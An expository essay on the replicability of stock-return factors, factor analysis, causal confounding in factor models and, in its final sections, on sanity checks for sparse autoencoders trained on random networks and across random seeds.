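Many original studies gave every stock equal weight, so microcaps, the smallest companies, dominated the results. *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)*, a blog post comparing the studies, quotes Hou, Xue and Zhang's figures, which put microcaps at 60.7 per cent of stocks but only 3.2 per cent of the market's value. To reduce the influence of microcaps, Hou, Xue and Zhang weighted stocks by market value and set the boundaries between groups using only companies on the New York Stock Exchange. A predictor that fails under these rules may still be real among small companies, where trading is difficult and mispricing can last. But it would matter much less to a large investor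 and would be little evidence about the companies that make up most of the market's value.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen also measured something different. Hou, Xue and Zhang tested a portfolio's average return, while Jensen and his co-authors tested its alpha, the part left after allowing for its exposure to the whole market. In the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), a portfolio's return above cash, r, is

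r = α + βr_M + e

where r_M is the market's return above cash, β is how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and e is noise. Suppose a strategy buys steady stocks with a β of 0.5 and sells volatile ones with a β of 1.5, so that its own β is −1. If the market beats cash by 0.6 per cent a month, the strategy should lose 0.6 per cent a month. If it breaks even instead, its average return is zero but its alpha is 0.6. It fails one study's test and may pass the other's.

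Their statistical standard differed too. Hou, Xue and Zhang judged each anomaly separately. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen sorted factors into 13 themes and estimated them jointly, so that evidence for one factor counted towards similar ones. Here is a simplified example. A factor has an estimated alpha of 0.30 per cent a month with a standard error of 0.18, so t is only 1.7. Similar factors have true alphas that average 0.40 and typically differ from that average by 0.10. Combining the two sources of information gives

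(0.10² × 0.30 + 0.18² × 0.40) / (0.10² + 0.18²) = 0.38

with an uncertainty of about 0.09. The combined estimate is more than four times its uncertainty, so a factor that failed on its own now passes easily. This is why Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen say that a large number of factors can strengthen the evidence. The method is reasonable if the factors really are alike, but it would also pass on an error that affected the whole theme, such as an average inflated by selective publication.

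The international data help test these predictors, since most of the original researchers searched only American stocks. But the 93 countries are not 93 independent tests, because their markets share booms and crashes.

A measurement artefact could pass all these checks. Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti (2026) describe one in corporate bond prices in *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis*. Suppose a bond is worth 100 in two successive months but is wrongly recorded at 98 in the first. It looks cheap that month and then appears to gain 2 per cent. Another bond, wrongly recorded at 102, looks expensive and then appears to lose 2 per cent. A researcher who sorts bonds by price will find that cheap ones do better, although no true price has changed. New data with the same kind of recording errors would show the same pattern, just as new test-takers reproduce a difficulty factor.

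Some bond studies also removed extreme returns after the fact, which used information no investor had at the time. Dickerson and colleagues corrected both problems for 108 signals, and most previously reported factors no longer had a significant alpha.

### The hidden search

López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, argue that neither optimists nor pessimists can work out the share of false factors from published results. They prove that when researchers search many possibilities and report a selected one, the original test statistics alone do not determine the false discovery rate.

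A paper that reports a t-statistic of 2.5 would look the same in two different cases. In the first, the researcher ran a single test of a predictor whose true return is 2.5 standard errors above zero. In the second, the researcher tried 100 worthless versions, changing the sample, the weighting and the definition, and reported the best. If the versions were independent, the best t-statistic would be about 2.5 on average.

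A fixed hurdle doesn't solve this. If researchers try 100 independent, worthless versions of a predictor, the best has roughly a one-in-eight chance of a t-statistic above 3. In practice, versions of one predictor overlap a good deal, so the chance with 100 of them is lower, but readers don't know how much they overlap or how many the researchers tried.

López de Prado and Fabozzi's lower bounds suggest that most reported discoveries are false, according to mrzepczynski (2026), in *False discovery rate in finance*. But these bounds depend on a model of how researchers search, and assuming shorter searches would lower them. The proof is more persuasive than these estimates. It leaves researchers two options, to record the whole search or to test the result on new data.

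### Mined ratios and peer-reviewed predictors

Chen and colleagues did both to find out whether a predictor that had passed peer review, usually with an economic explanation, would last longer than one found by blind search.

They started with 242 measures of company finances, nearly all standard accounting items. The computer divided each measure by each of 65 others, and also divided each measure's yearly change by the previous year's value of each of the 65. Removing duplicates left 29,315 ratios, most of which no economist would think to calculate.

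They compared these ratios with 173 published predictors. For each predictor, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic larger than 2 in the original study's sample period. They scaled all the portfolios to a return of 1 per cent a month within that period, then compared their returns afterwards.

The published predictors kept 53 per cent of their original return on average, and the mined ratios kept 51 per cent. The figures differ slightly in the paper's December 2025 revision, from which Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha* quotes 56 per cent for the predictors and 50 or 51 for the ratios. The difference between predictors and ratios is small in both versions. It also stayed small when Chen and colleagues used only mined ratios whose t-statistics and returns closely matched those of the published predictor, and when they removed ratios whose returns correlated with the predictor's.

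Famous predictors did not clearly stand out either. Trading on the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, which Eugene Fama and Kenneth French made central to the field in 1992, earned 0.61 per cent a month after their sample ended. Mined ratios with similar original results earned 0.65 per cent. Momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, earned 0.72 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent for its mined counterparts.

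The blind search found patterns before economists published them. Using only data from 1963 to 1980, Chen and colleagues listed the 20 measures that gave the strongest results when used as numerators. All 20 fitted themes that researchers later wrote about, including investment, share and debt issues, and growth in inventories. For example, growth in total assets predicted low returns, a finding that appeared in journals only in the 2000s. On average, these measures kept all their predictive power from 1981 to 2004 but weakened greatly after that. A rule that discarded every pattern without an accepted explanation would have thrown away many of them in 1980.

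Whether a blind search succeeds depends on the data. Chen and colleagues also formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for example by buying stocks whose symbol begins with A and selling those whose symbol begins with B. Some had t-statistics above 2 in the original samples, but their average return afterwards was about zero. The ticker search was about a ninth the size of the accounting search and gave far worse results.

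They explain this with a simple model. A predictor's average return in the sample is μ + ε, where μ is a stable part that continues and ε is luck. If both vary around zero across the candidates, with normal distributions and variances τ² and s², the share of the observed return that we should expect to continue is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. None of the return continues for portfolios based on ticker letters, however few the researcher tries, because τ² is zero. Accounting ratios have a large τ², so much of their return continues even after tens of thousands of tests.

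Multiple testing is still a concern. Testing twice as many accounting ratios of the same quality would roughly double both the false discoveries and the real ones, leaving the false share unchanged. But a longer search may include worse candidates, which would raise that share, and a reader of one published result doesn't know how good the candidates were. The ratios also had an advantage over the tickers. Accountants record assets, debts and inventories because people already believe they matter to a company's value, so theory shaped the data even though it didn't guide the search.

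### A good explanation as evidence

Economists had reason to expect predictors explained by risk to last. Investors who learn that a stock is risky still want to be paid for bearing the risk, whereas a predictor that works because investors make a mistake should fade as they learn. In his textbook, Cochrane therefore called understanding the economic sources of risk "the best hope" for finding factors that hold up out of sample.

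Two of the three researchers read each original paper and classified its explanation. They counted 34 predictors attributed to risk, 105 to mispricing and 34 with no clear explanation. The predictors attributed to risk lost 66 per cent of their return after the original sample, compared with 43 per cent for the rest. Because the risk group is small, this difference is only marginally significant and does not establish that risk explanations make a predictor worse. But predictors with risk explanations clearly do decay after the original sample.

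Mathematical models did not help either. Only 24 of the 173 predictors had one, and the more rigorous the model, the less of the return remained. One paper used an elaborate model of the whole economy, carefully matched to American data, to explain why companies that own a lot of real estate had high returns. From 2005 to 2023, the predictor earned 0.08 per cent a month. The trend is weak evidence, however, because only six predictors had the most rigorous kind of model.

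Chen and colleagues suspect that peer review mislabels mispricing as risk. Alpha Architect, an investment firm, suggests instead that publishing a real risk factor attracts investors who are willing to bear that risk, and their buying lowers the factor's future return. This could explain some of the decay, but it would also make a lasting return a poor test of whether a factor reflects risk.

Varma goes further and says that predictors with less theory behind them do better. Predictors without a clear explanation did slightly outperform. But many of them use past stock returns, which the accounting ratios leave out, so the type of data may explain their success. Varma also quotes Peter Brown of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, who argued that strong signals that made sense "would have long-ago been traded out". If Brown is right, market predictors that are easy to understand may stop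 working sooner. This reasoning does not apply to proteins or chess, which do not change when people understand them.

An explanation is weak evidence when its author could have explained the opposite result just as well. Once economists know that a group of stocks has high returns, they can usually think of a reason why it is risky or why investors misjudge it. The peer-reviewed explanations added almost nothing to the original t-statistics as predictors of future returns. This counts against Harvey, Liu and Zhu's proposal to give theory-based factors a lower hurdle, at least when the theory may have come after the result.

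Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to theory as practised in papers published between 1973 and 2016. Methods have changed since then, and theories that make risky predictions in advance might do better. In the December 2025 revision, whose conclusion himaginary (2026) reproduces, Chen and colleagues add that they tested predictors one at a time. An investor who combines many predictors also needs to know which ones rise and fall together.

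## Common factors in stock returns and what they represent

To build a return predictor, researchers start with a characteristic they have chosen, such as asset growth. They can also start from the returns and look for stocks that rise and fall together. This second method is factor analysis again, with stocks in place of mental tests and days in place of people, and the factors it finds have no names.

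Stock returns tend to move together. Pukthuanthong, Roll and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *A Protocol for Factor Identification*, report that the S&P 500 index of large American companies had an annual volatility of 16.3 per cent from 2001 to 2010, while its members averaged 36.1 per cent. If 500 such stocks moved independently, an equal investment in each would have had a volatility below 2 per cent (36.1/√500). Pukthuanthong and colleagues infer that there is more than one common factor, because the index's correlation with a broad bond index was only −0.04.

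### The random-matrix noise band

To count the factors, researchers need to know what eigenvalues unrelated stocks would produce. Parallel analysis answers this by simulation, but for large datasets there is a formula, due to Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur. If N unrelated stocks have T days of returns, nearly all the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix fall between

(1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))²

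With 500 stocks and 1,250 days, about five years of trading, N/T is 0.4 and its square root is 0.632. The band runs from 0.14 to 2.66. With unlimited data every eigenvalue would be exactly 1, but here 124,750 correlations must be estimated from 1,250 days. The old rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 would produce well over a hundred factors from this noise.

In 1999, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues made the comparison in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, using 1,309 days of returns for 406 S&P 500 stocks. The upper edge of the band was 2.42. The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times that, and its factor had roughly equal weights on all the stocks, so it represented the market as a whole.

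The market factor accounts for about 15 per cent of the total variance, which leaves less for noise and lowers the band of eigenvalues expected from noise. Laloux and colleagues treated the noise variance as adjustable and got the best fit at 74 per cent of the total, which puts the band's upper edge at about 1.79. About 94 per cent of the eigenvalues then fell in the band. The other 6 per cent, about 24 factors, accounted for 26 per cent of the variance.

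The researchers chose the 74 per cent to fit the data, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice. A second check had no adjustable parameters. If a factor is pure noise, its weights on the stocks should follow a bell curve. The weights of factors well inside the band did, but the market factor's weights looked very different.

An eigenvalue inside the band can still belong to a real factor. Suppose ten of the 500 stocks have correlations of 0.05 with one another, and all other correlations are zero. Their common factor has a true eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, so it can't be distinguished from noise when the band reaches 2.66. With 12,500 days of returns, the band's upper edge would drop to 1.44 and the factor would be detectable. Kwapień, Drożdż and Oświęcimka found a similar effect in 100 large American stocks in *The bulk of the stock market correlation matrix is not pure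 noise*, where more eigenvalues left the band as they used longer series. But 12,500 trading days is about 50 years, and few groups of companies stay related in the same way for that long.

A factor with a small eigenvalue can also matter a great deal to investors, who often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that return. In *Factors that Fit the Time Series and Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Lettau and Pelger modified principal components analysis to fit average returns as well, and found weak factors with high Sharpe ratios that the ordinary method misses.

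*Three Common Factors* (Andreou, Gagliardini and colleagues, 2025) found at least three common factors in stock returns. No combination of the standard Fama–French factors, which are portfolios built from characteristics such as company size, fully reproduces them. In out-of-sample tests, the common factors still explained average returns better than standard models did.

### A protocol for risk factors

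Investors may earn nothing for exposure to a common factor. Airline shares may all fall when fuel prices rise, but an investor can make that risk negligible by also holding many other companies, so in theory there is no extra return for bearing it. Pukthuanthong and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a genuine risk factor. It must be related to the covariance matrix of returns, it must be priced, meaning that stocks more exposed to it earn different average returns, and the reward must be plausible for the risk. They tested 15 well-known candidates on American stocks from 1965 to 2014.

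For the first condition, they extracted ten principal components in each of five periods. Because of the rotation problem, one component may mix several real influences, so comparing candidates with components one at a time would reveal little. They therefore used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sum of candidates and the weighted sum of components that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The best pair correlated at about 0.99 or higher in every period, compared with the roughly 0.6 that noise would give in samples of this size.

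A candidate passed if it contributed significantly to enough of these pairs, with an average t-statistic above 1.96. Nine passed, although the average t-statistic was only 1.94 for the one based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

To see whether the nine factors were priced, they estimated each stock's beta on each factor. Every month they then regressed the stocks' returns on these betas. The slope on a factor's beta is that month's reward for exposure to the factor, and its average over all months is the factor's premium. After a correction for errors in the betas, the market's premium was 0.44 per cent a month (t = 2.9), the profitability factor's was 0.19 (t = 2.9), and the size factor's was 0.05 (t = 0.5). As a further check, they sorted stocks on their betas to build a long-short portfolio for each factor.

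The third condition limits the Sharpe ratio. An annual return of 10 per cent above cash with a standard deviation of 16 per cent, typical of a good stock index, gives a ratio of about 0.6. A much higher ratio would look more like mispricing than compensation for risk. They added each factor's long-short portfolio to the market portfolio, and no combination had a Sharpe ratio significantly above 0.6.

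| Candidates | Related to covariance matrix? | Priced? | Sharpe ratio plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, profitability, credit spread, interest-rate gap, unexpected inflation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size, value, momentum, long-term reversal | Yes | Not consistently | Yes |
| Investment, short-term reversal, liquidity, industrial production, expected inflation, risk-free rate | No | Not tested | Not tested |

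The evidence for the credit spread and the interest-rate gap is weaker than the table suggests. Their premiums were significant at the usual 5 per cent level only when the regressions also included company characteristics.

Value failed because companies with a high ratio of book value to market value earned high returns, but stocks that merely moved with them did not. Combining the market with portfolios sorted by this ratio or by momentum also produced Sharpe ratios significantly above 0.6. Pukthuanthong and colleagues read these results as possible profit opportunities rather than rewards for risk.

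### Risk or investor sentiment

A factor that meets all three conditions is probably more than noise, but it may not represent risk in the sense the protocol intends. Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018), in *Interpreting Factor Models*, argue that tests of this kind cannot distinguish a reward for risk from the effects of sentiment, by which they mean mistaken beliefs and other distortions in what investors want to buy. Their argument runs as follows:

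1. A few common factors account for most of the co-movement in returns.
2. Sentiment pushes the prices of some stocks too high and others too low.
3. Arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing, buy the cheap stocks and sell the expensive ones.
4. If the mispricing is unrelated to the common factors, arbitrageurs can spread their trades over many stocks and take little risk. They trade heavily, and the mispricing disappears.
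5. If the mispriced stocks share a common factor, the trades all win or lose together. Arbitrageurs hold back, and the mispricing survives.
6. The mispricing that remains therefore lines up with common factors, just as a reward for risk would.

For example, suppose sentiment has made 100 stocks too cheap, so that each should earn an extra 0.5 per cent a month. Each stock's return also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. A portfolio of all 100 then has a standard deviation of 1 per cent and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.73 (0.5 × √12), so arbitrageurs would rush to buy it. If the stocks also share a factor with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the portfolio's standard deviation rises to 5.1 per cent and its Sharpe ratio falls to 0.34. Arbitrageurs now find the opportunity much less attractive, so it can last. It also meets all three of the protocol's conditions,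 although it comes entirely from mispricing.

Cochrane argued that behavioural explanations do not naturally produce covariance. A mistake by investors might explain why recent winners keep winning, but it doesn't obviously explain why those winners all rise and fall together the next month. Kozak and colleagues reply that if the winners didn't move together, arbitrageurs would already have removed the extra return.

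If this is right, factors extracted from co-movement alone should also explain average returns. Kozak and colleagues found that a few of these factors (principal components) did about as well as popular factor models on portfolios built from known anomalies. So a named factor's success in explaining average returns is little evidence for the economic story behind its name.

*Mispricing Factors*, by Stambaugh and Yuan, provides a possible example. They built two factors from 11 anomalies thought to reflect mispricing. Together with market and size factors, these explained a large set of anomalies better than leading models did. Measures of investor sentiment predicted the two factors' returns, especially on the overpriced stocks. Overpricing should last longer than underpricing because selling short is harder than buying. The sentiment evidence bears on the cause because it comes from outside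 the returns and the factor model.

The argument depends on arbitrageurs being effective. Pukthuanthong and colleagues found high Sharpe ratios for momentum and book-to-market portfolios, and Lettau and Pelger found them for weak factors, which suggests that arbitrageurs leave some easy profits untaken. But the central point requires only that sentiment can produce a priced common factor, and Pukthuanthong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a return spread between high and low betas need not come from risk.

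### Controls that reverse a factor's sign

Both sides of this dispute largely accept the estimated premiums. López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, argue that many such estimates are wrong because researchers control for the wrong variables. They call the result a factor mirage and stress that it can arise from a single honest test, so corrections for multiple testing do not remove it.

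A regression can misestimate a factor's effect on returns if it omits a confounder, a variable that influences both the factor and the returns. Suppose the factor's true effect is 0.2, while a company's debt has an effect of −0.5 on returns and a correlation of 0.6 with the factor. With all variables scaled to a variance of 1, a regression that omits debt estimates the factor's effect as 0.2 + (−0.5 × 0.6) = −0.1, which would lead an investor to sell stocks they should buy.

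Adding a collider, a variable that both the factor and the return influence, can do the same damage. CFA Institute's *The Factor Mirage* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who studies the quality of companies and controls for return on equity, which depends on both profitability and stock performance. To see how the sign flips, let X be the factor and let the return be

Y = 0.2X + e

The collider is C = X + Y + u, where Y = 0.2X + e, and X, e and u are independent with a variance of 1. Among companies with the same C, those with a higher X tend to have a lower Y, because the two have to add up to about the same total. A regression of Y on X alone gives the correct coefficient, 0.2, and explains 4 per cent of the variance. Adding C raises the explained variance to 52 per cent but changes the coefficient to −0.4, so a researcher who chose the model with the better fit would get the wrong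 coefficient.

A variable recorded before a return cannot be a consequence of it, so forecasters can rule out reverse causation by checking dates. This check helps less in explaining past returns with factors measured over the same period.

López de Prado and Zoonekynd looked for colliders among the factors of 85 commercial risk models. They used the PC algorithm, which begins by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are unrelated once others are held fixed, then uses the pattern of remaining links to infer the direction of some of them.

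They list 26 cases in which adding a collider reversed the sign of a coefficient and improved the fit. In a model for Chile, the coefficient linking growth to earnings yield went from 0.08 to −0.03, while the adjusted share of variance explained rose from 10 to 23 per cent. The list contains only 13 distinct results, because it pairs long-term and short-term versions of the same models with identical figures. Some coefficients are tiny, such as one that went from 0.0003 to −0.0003. The regressions relate factors to one another, so they do not show that any investor lost money through a reversed sign.

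The protocol that López de Prado and Zoonekynd propose has seven steps:

1. Choose the variables and state what the model is for.
2. Draw a causal graph, using algorithms and economic knowledge, and consider alternatives to it.
3. Use the graph to decide which variables to control for.
4. Estimate the effect, and ask how strong a missing confounder would have to be to reverse it.
5. Turn the estimated effects into a portfolio.
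6. Test the portfolio on past and simulated data.
7. Correct for the number of models tried.

Their checklist also includes whether every control variable is economically interpretable, which would probably exclude an unnamed principal component. They criticise a method that controls for such components, because nobody has shown whether the components are confounders, which belong in the regression, or colliders, which do not. A researcher who cannot say what a factor is will struggle to place it on a causal graph, and so to tell which of the two it is.

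### Learning causes from market data

The proposal depends on a correct causal graph. CXO Advisory points out that the study behind the protocol does not show that causal methods improve performance. *The Factor Mirage* cites a multi-factor index whose Sharpe ratio has been only 0.17 since 2007, but overfitting and decay after publication could also explain the low ratio.

*Is Causality Necessary for Efficient Portfolios?* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2025) disputes a stronger claim from the same research programme, that no portfolio can be efficient without a causal model. Rodriguez Dominguez argues that in the standard theory of portfolio choice, forecasts are good enough if they point in broadly the right direction, rank assets correctly and have the right size. Omitting a cause usually reduces a model's performance somewhat, and reverses signs only in special cases. This is a good answer for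 an investor who wants returns, but it does not help identify what a factor represents. He accepts that explaining returns and testing portfolios against crises require causal inference.

For that purpose, the greater difficulty is that markets keep changing. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance*, show that the correlation between Pfizer and Boeing shares strengthened in 2020, perhaps because vaccine news raised hopes for air travel, and had weakened again by 2023. They warn that the PC algorithm gives incorrect results when relationships shift like this. Many such algorithms also assume that relationships are linear and immediate as well as constant, and *Causal Discovery in Financial Markets* (2023) found that Apple's returns and the Fama–French factors violate all three assumptions. The graph from the 85 risk models has a related weakness. It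 includes any link that appeared in at least a third of them, so a link absent from most of the models could still determine which controls are correct.

Dong and colleagues suggest adding time as a variable so that the algorithm can detect which relationships change, and they argue that these changes can also help reveal the direction of cause and effect. Two other problems are that prices may react within seconds while researchers use daily returns, and that important causes may be missing from the data. To find hidden causes, Dong and colleagues look for the mathematical pattern that a few common causes produce in the relationships among many variables. Spearman's check on the correlations of four tests is the simplest case of this approach. Thomson's model showed that correlations can pass that check when the hidden cause is thousands of small influences added together.

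## Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks and with different seeds

Language models are a test case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), roughly as boxes were for factor analysis. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features, but people can read the text that activates a feature and judge whether a proposed label fits. This makes it easier to catch mistakes that might go unnoticed in a protein model. As controls, researchers have trained SAEs on networks with random weights and retrained them with different random seeds.

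### Plausible explanations for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begin by looking up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

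| Version | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Initial | The weights before any training |
| Randomised | Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random weights, but the trained embeddings |
| Noise control | The trained model, with a fresh random embedding each time a token occurs |

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, a language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote an explanation. The model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens really activated the feature. If the explanation is useless, these judgements are no better than guesses.

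The random networks scored about as well as the trained ones in many settings, and only the noise control did much worse. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations with broadly similar accuracy. An automated pipeline could therefore report thousands of well-explained features in a network that had learned nothing.

SAEs probably find interpretable features in random networks because the networks still receive structured text. Except in the noise control, each token gets the same embedding every time, and random weights transform it in a consistent way. Suppose the embeddings are x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. An SAE can then find a feature for the word "small" or "tasks", as it did in the random networks, and a language model can easily explain it. Simulations by Heap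 and colleagues suggest that random layers may even make the activations sparser, but Heap and colleagues leave open whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the input.

Some of the explanations described concepts that the features' activations didn't support. For example, one feature in a randomised network was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

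The features did differ in the range of tokens that activated them, which the average scores did not show. Heap and colleagues measured this range with entropy, which is low when a feature's activity is concentrated on one token and high when it is spread over many. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random networks. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

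An early version of the paper suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned. The current version says the problem lies in the scores instead, and that SAEs may capture much more in trained models than in random ones. The entropy results support this narrower conclusion because they show that the features were not all alike.

The noise control resembles parallel analysis. A random network is a stricter control than noise because it keeps the structure of the input and removes only the learning. A feature that passes the noise control may still reflect the text rather than the model.

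### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and an SAE with 73,728 features. One version gave each feature a random direction and kept it fixed during training. Another did the same with the pattern that activates each feature. A milder version let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

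The mild version nearly matched a normal SAE. Its features had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90, and in one type of SAE it explained 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent. It did as well as the normal SAE on a test of causal editing, in which researchers replace the values of selected features for Paris with their values for Tokyo. The edit succeeds if the model changes its answer for Paris's country from France to Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

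These directions were only partly random, because training could still change them a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that lowers the training loss. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse, explaining about 60 per cent of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs.

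Even so, a score of 0.6 from random directions is a reason to be cautious about intervention tests. The editing procedure learns which features to replace, and with tens of thousands to choose from, it can often find a group that works. Success then shows that the group contains the information, but not that each feature in it is a separate part of the model.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained SAEs with the right number of features and the right sparsity. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while TopK, which keeps only the k largest values, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A regularity that scientists have overlooked may well be rare, so an SAE could miss it even if it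 reconstructs the activations well.

### How often a feature reappears

If an SAE finds real parts of a model, a second SAE trained with a different random seed should find most of them again. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that as few as 30 per cent of the features were shared, according to Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

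An overall percentage doesn't show which features to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimated a reappearance rate for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, with 16,384 features each and 64 active at a time. Taking one SAE as the reference, they calculated

p̂_i = (1/95) Σ_k 1[max_j cos(e_i, e_j^(k)) ≥ 0.7]

Here e_i is the direction of feature i in the reference SAE, and e_j^(k) is the direction of feature j in the k-th of the other 95 SAEs. The bracket is 1 if the other SAE has a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with e_i, and 0 otherwise. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 SAEs has a rate of 0.8.

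Such a match would rarely happen by chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and among 16,384 random directions in that space, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. Learned features are not spread out evenly, so Lim and colleagues ran a better check on their own SAEs. They rotated one SAE's directions at random, which kept the angles between those directions the same, then compared the result with another SAE and found no pair with a cosine as high as 0.7.

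But two features with a cosine of 0.7 could still mean different things. They are about 45 degrees apart, as far as the verbal factor was from the general factor in the four ability tests. Psychologists, who get much higher similarities by chance, require at least 0.85 even for fair similarity. Lim and colleagues eased this worry by comparing when matched features were active. In two of their three settings, the median correlation between a stable feature's activity and its match's was 0.90, while the median correlation with the next closest feature's activity was at most 0.03.

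The SAEs trained on GPT-2 had an average reappearance rate of about 0.75, meaning that two of them shared about three quarters of their features, far more than the SAEs trained on Llama. The way of counting probably doesn't explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches when they allowed each feature only one partner. The models and the SAEs differed in several other ways.

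Few features reappeared at close to the average rate. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues call these groups stable and unstable.

The reappearance rate also distinguished random networks from trained ones, which the explanation scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had high explanation scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. This is encouraging for research on unnamed features, because calculating the reappearance rate requires only the features' directions, not labels.

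The unstable features weren't necessarily noise. Features in random networks tend to respond to single tokens, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens. An SAE with 16,384 features can't have one for every token, so different runs may have learned features for different tokens. If so, each feature would have responded to something real, and the features would have differed between runs because there were too few to cover every token.

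### What the unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features mattered by deleting them from the SAE's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. Because unstable features were active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, the researchers deleted four times as many of them. Deleting the unstable features still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than deleting the stable ones.

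Unstable features tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. One unstable feature, for example, responded to words beginning with "Tor", while a stable feature responded to expressions of purpose such as "so as to". Using only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

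These results are a good reason to look at stable features first. They are a weaker reason to discard the rest, because the deletion test averages over ordinary text, and a feature that matters greatly in one document out of a million would hardly change the average.

Other evidence also suggests that unstable features help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But that training also moved some features towards directions that reappeared less often.

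### Rotation within a shared region

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE were concentrated in a limited part of the activation space. The main directions of that part also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. SAEs from different runs seem to divide the same part of the space differently.

This resembles the rotation problem. Suppose one SAE has three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

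(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

Suppose a second SAE has these three instead:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The second set is a rotation of the first. Its directions are also orthogonal and span the same space. But no feature in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 all three features would count as lost. The Procrustes rotation that psychologists use would align the two sets perfectly.

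The sparsity of an SAE is supposed to prevent this, but it can fail when too many features share too few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but those in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Even so, the region they occupied was more similar from run to run than expected by chance.

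Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation shows only that crowding into a small region can cause instability, not that it does so in GPT-2. The shared region in GPT-2 is also very large. By their measure, the unstable features filled about 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, or 450 to 500, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Agreement on a region that large is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane.

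Lim and colleagues later found evidence that points the other way. They measured how close each feature was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, and found that features with closer neighbours were more likely to reappear. This closeness predicted stability better than any of the other five measures they tried. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region should leave more room for rotation. This result and the earlier one could both be true, because features can have close neighbours without being confined to a few dimensions, but rotation is probably not the whole explanation.

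### Sparsity and training length

Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens of training, about 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 features were active at a time, 56 per cent when 128 were active, and 3 per cent when 256 were active.

Most features in the last group had stopped responding to anything, and even among the rest, only about 16 per cent were stable. The activations in this model are lists of 512 numbers, so an SAE with 256 active features is hardly sparse. As a result, training may only weakly favour one set of directions over another.

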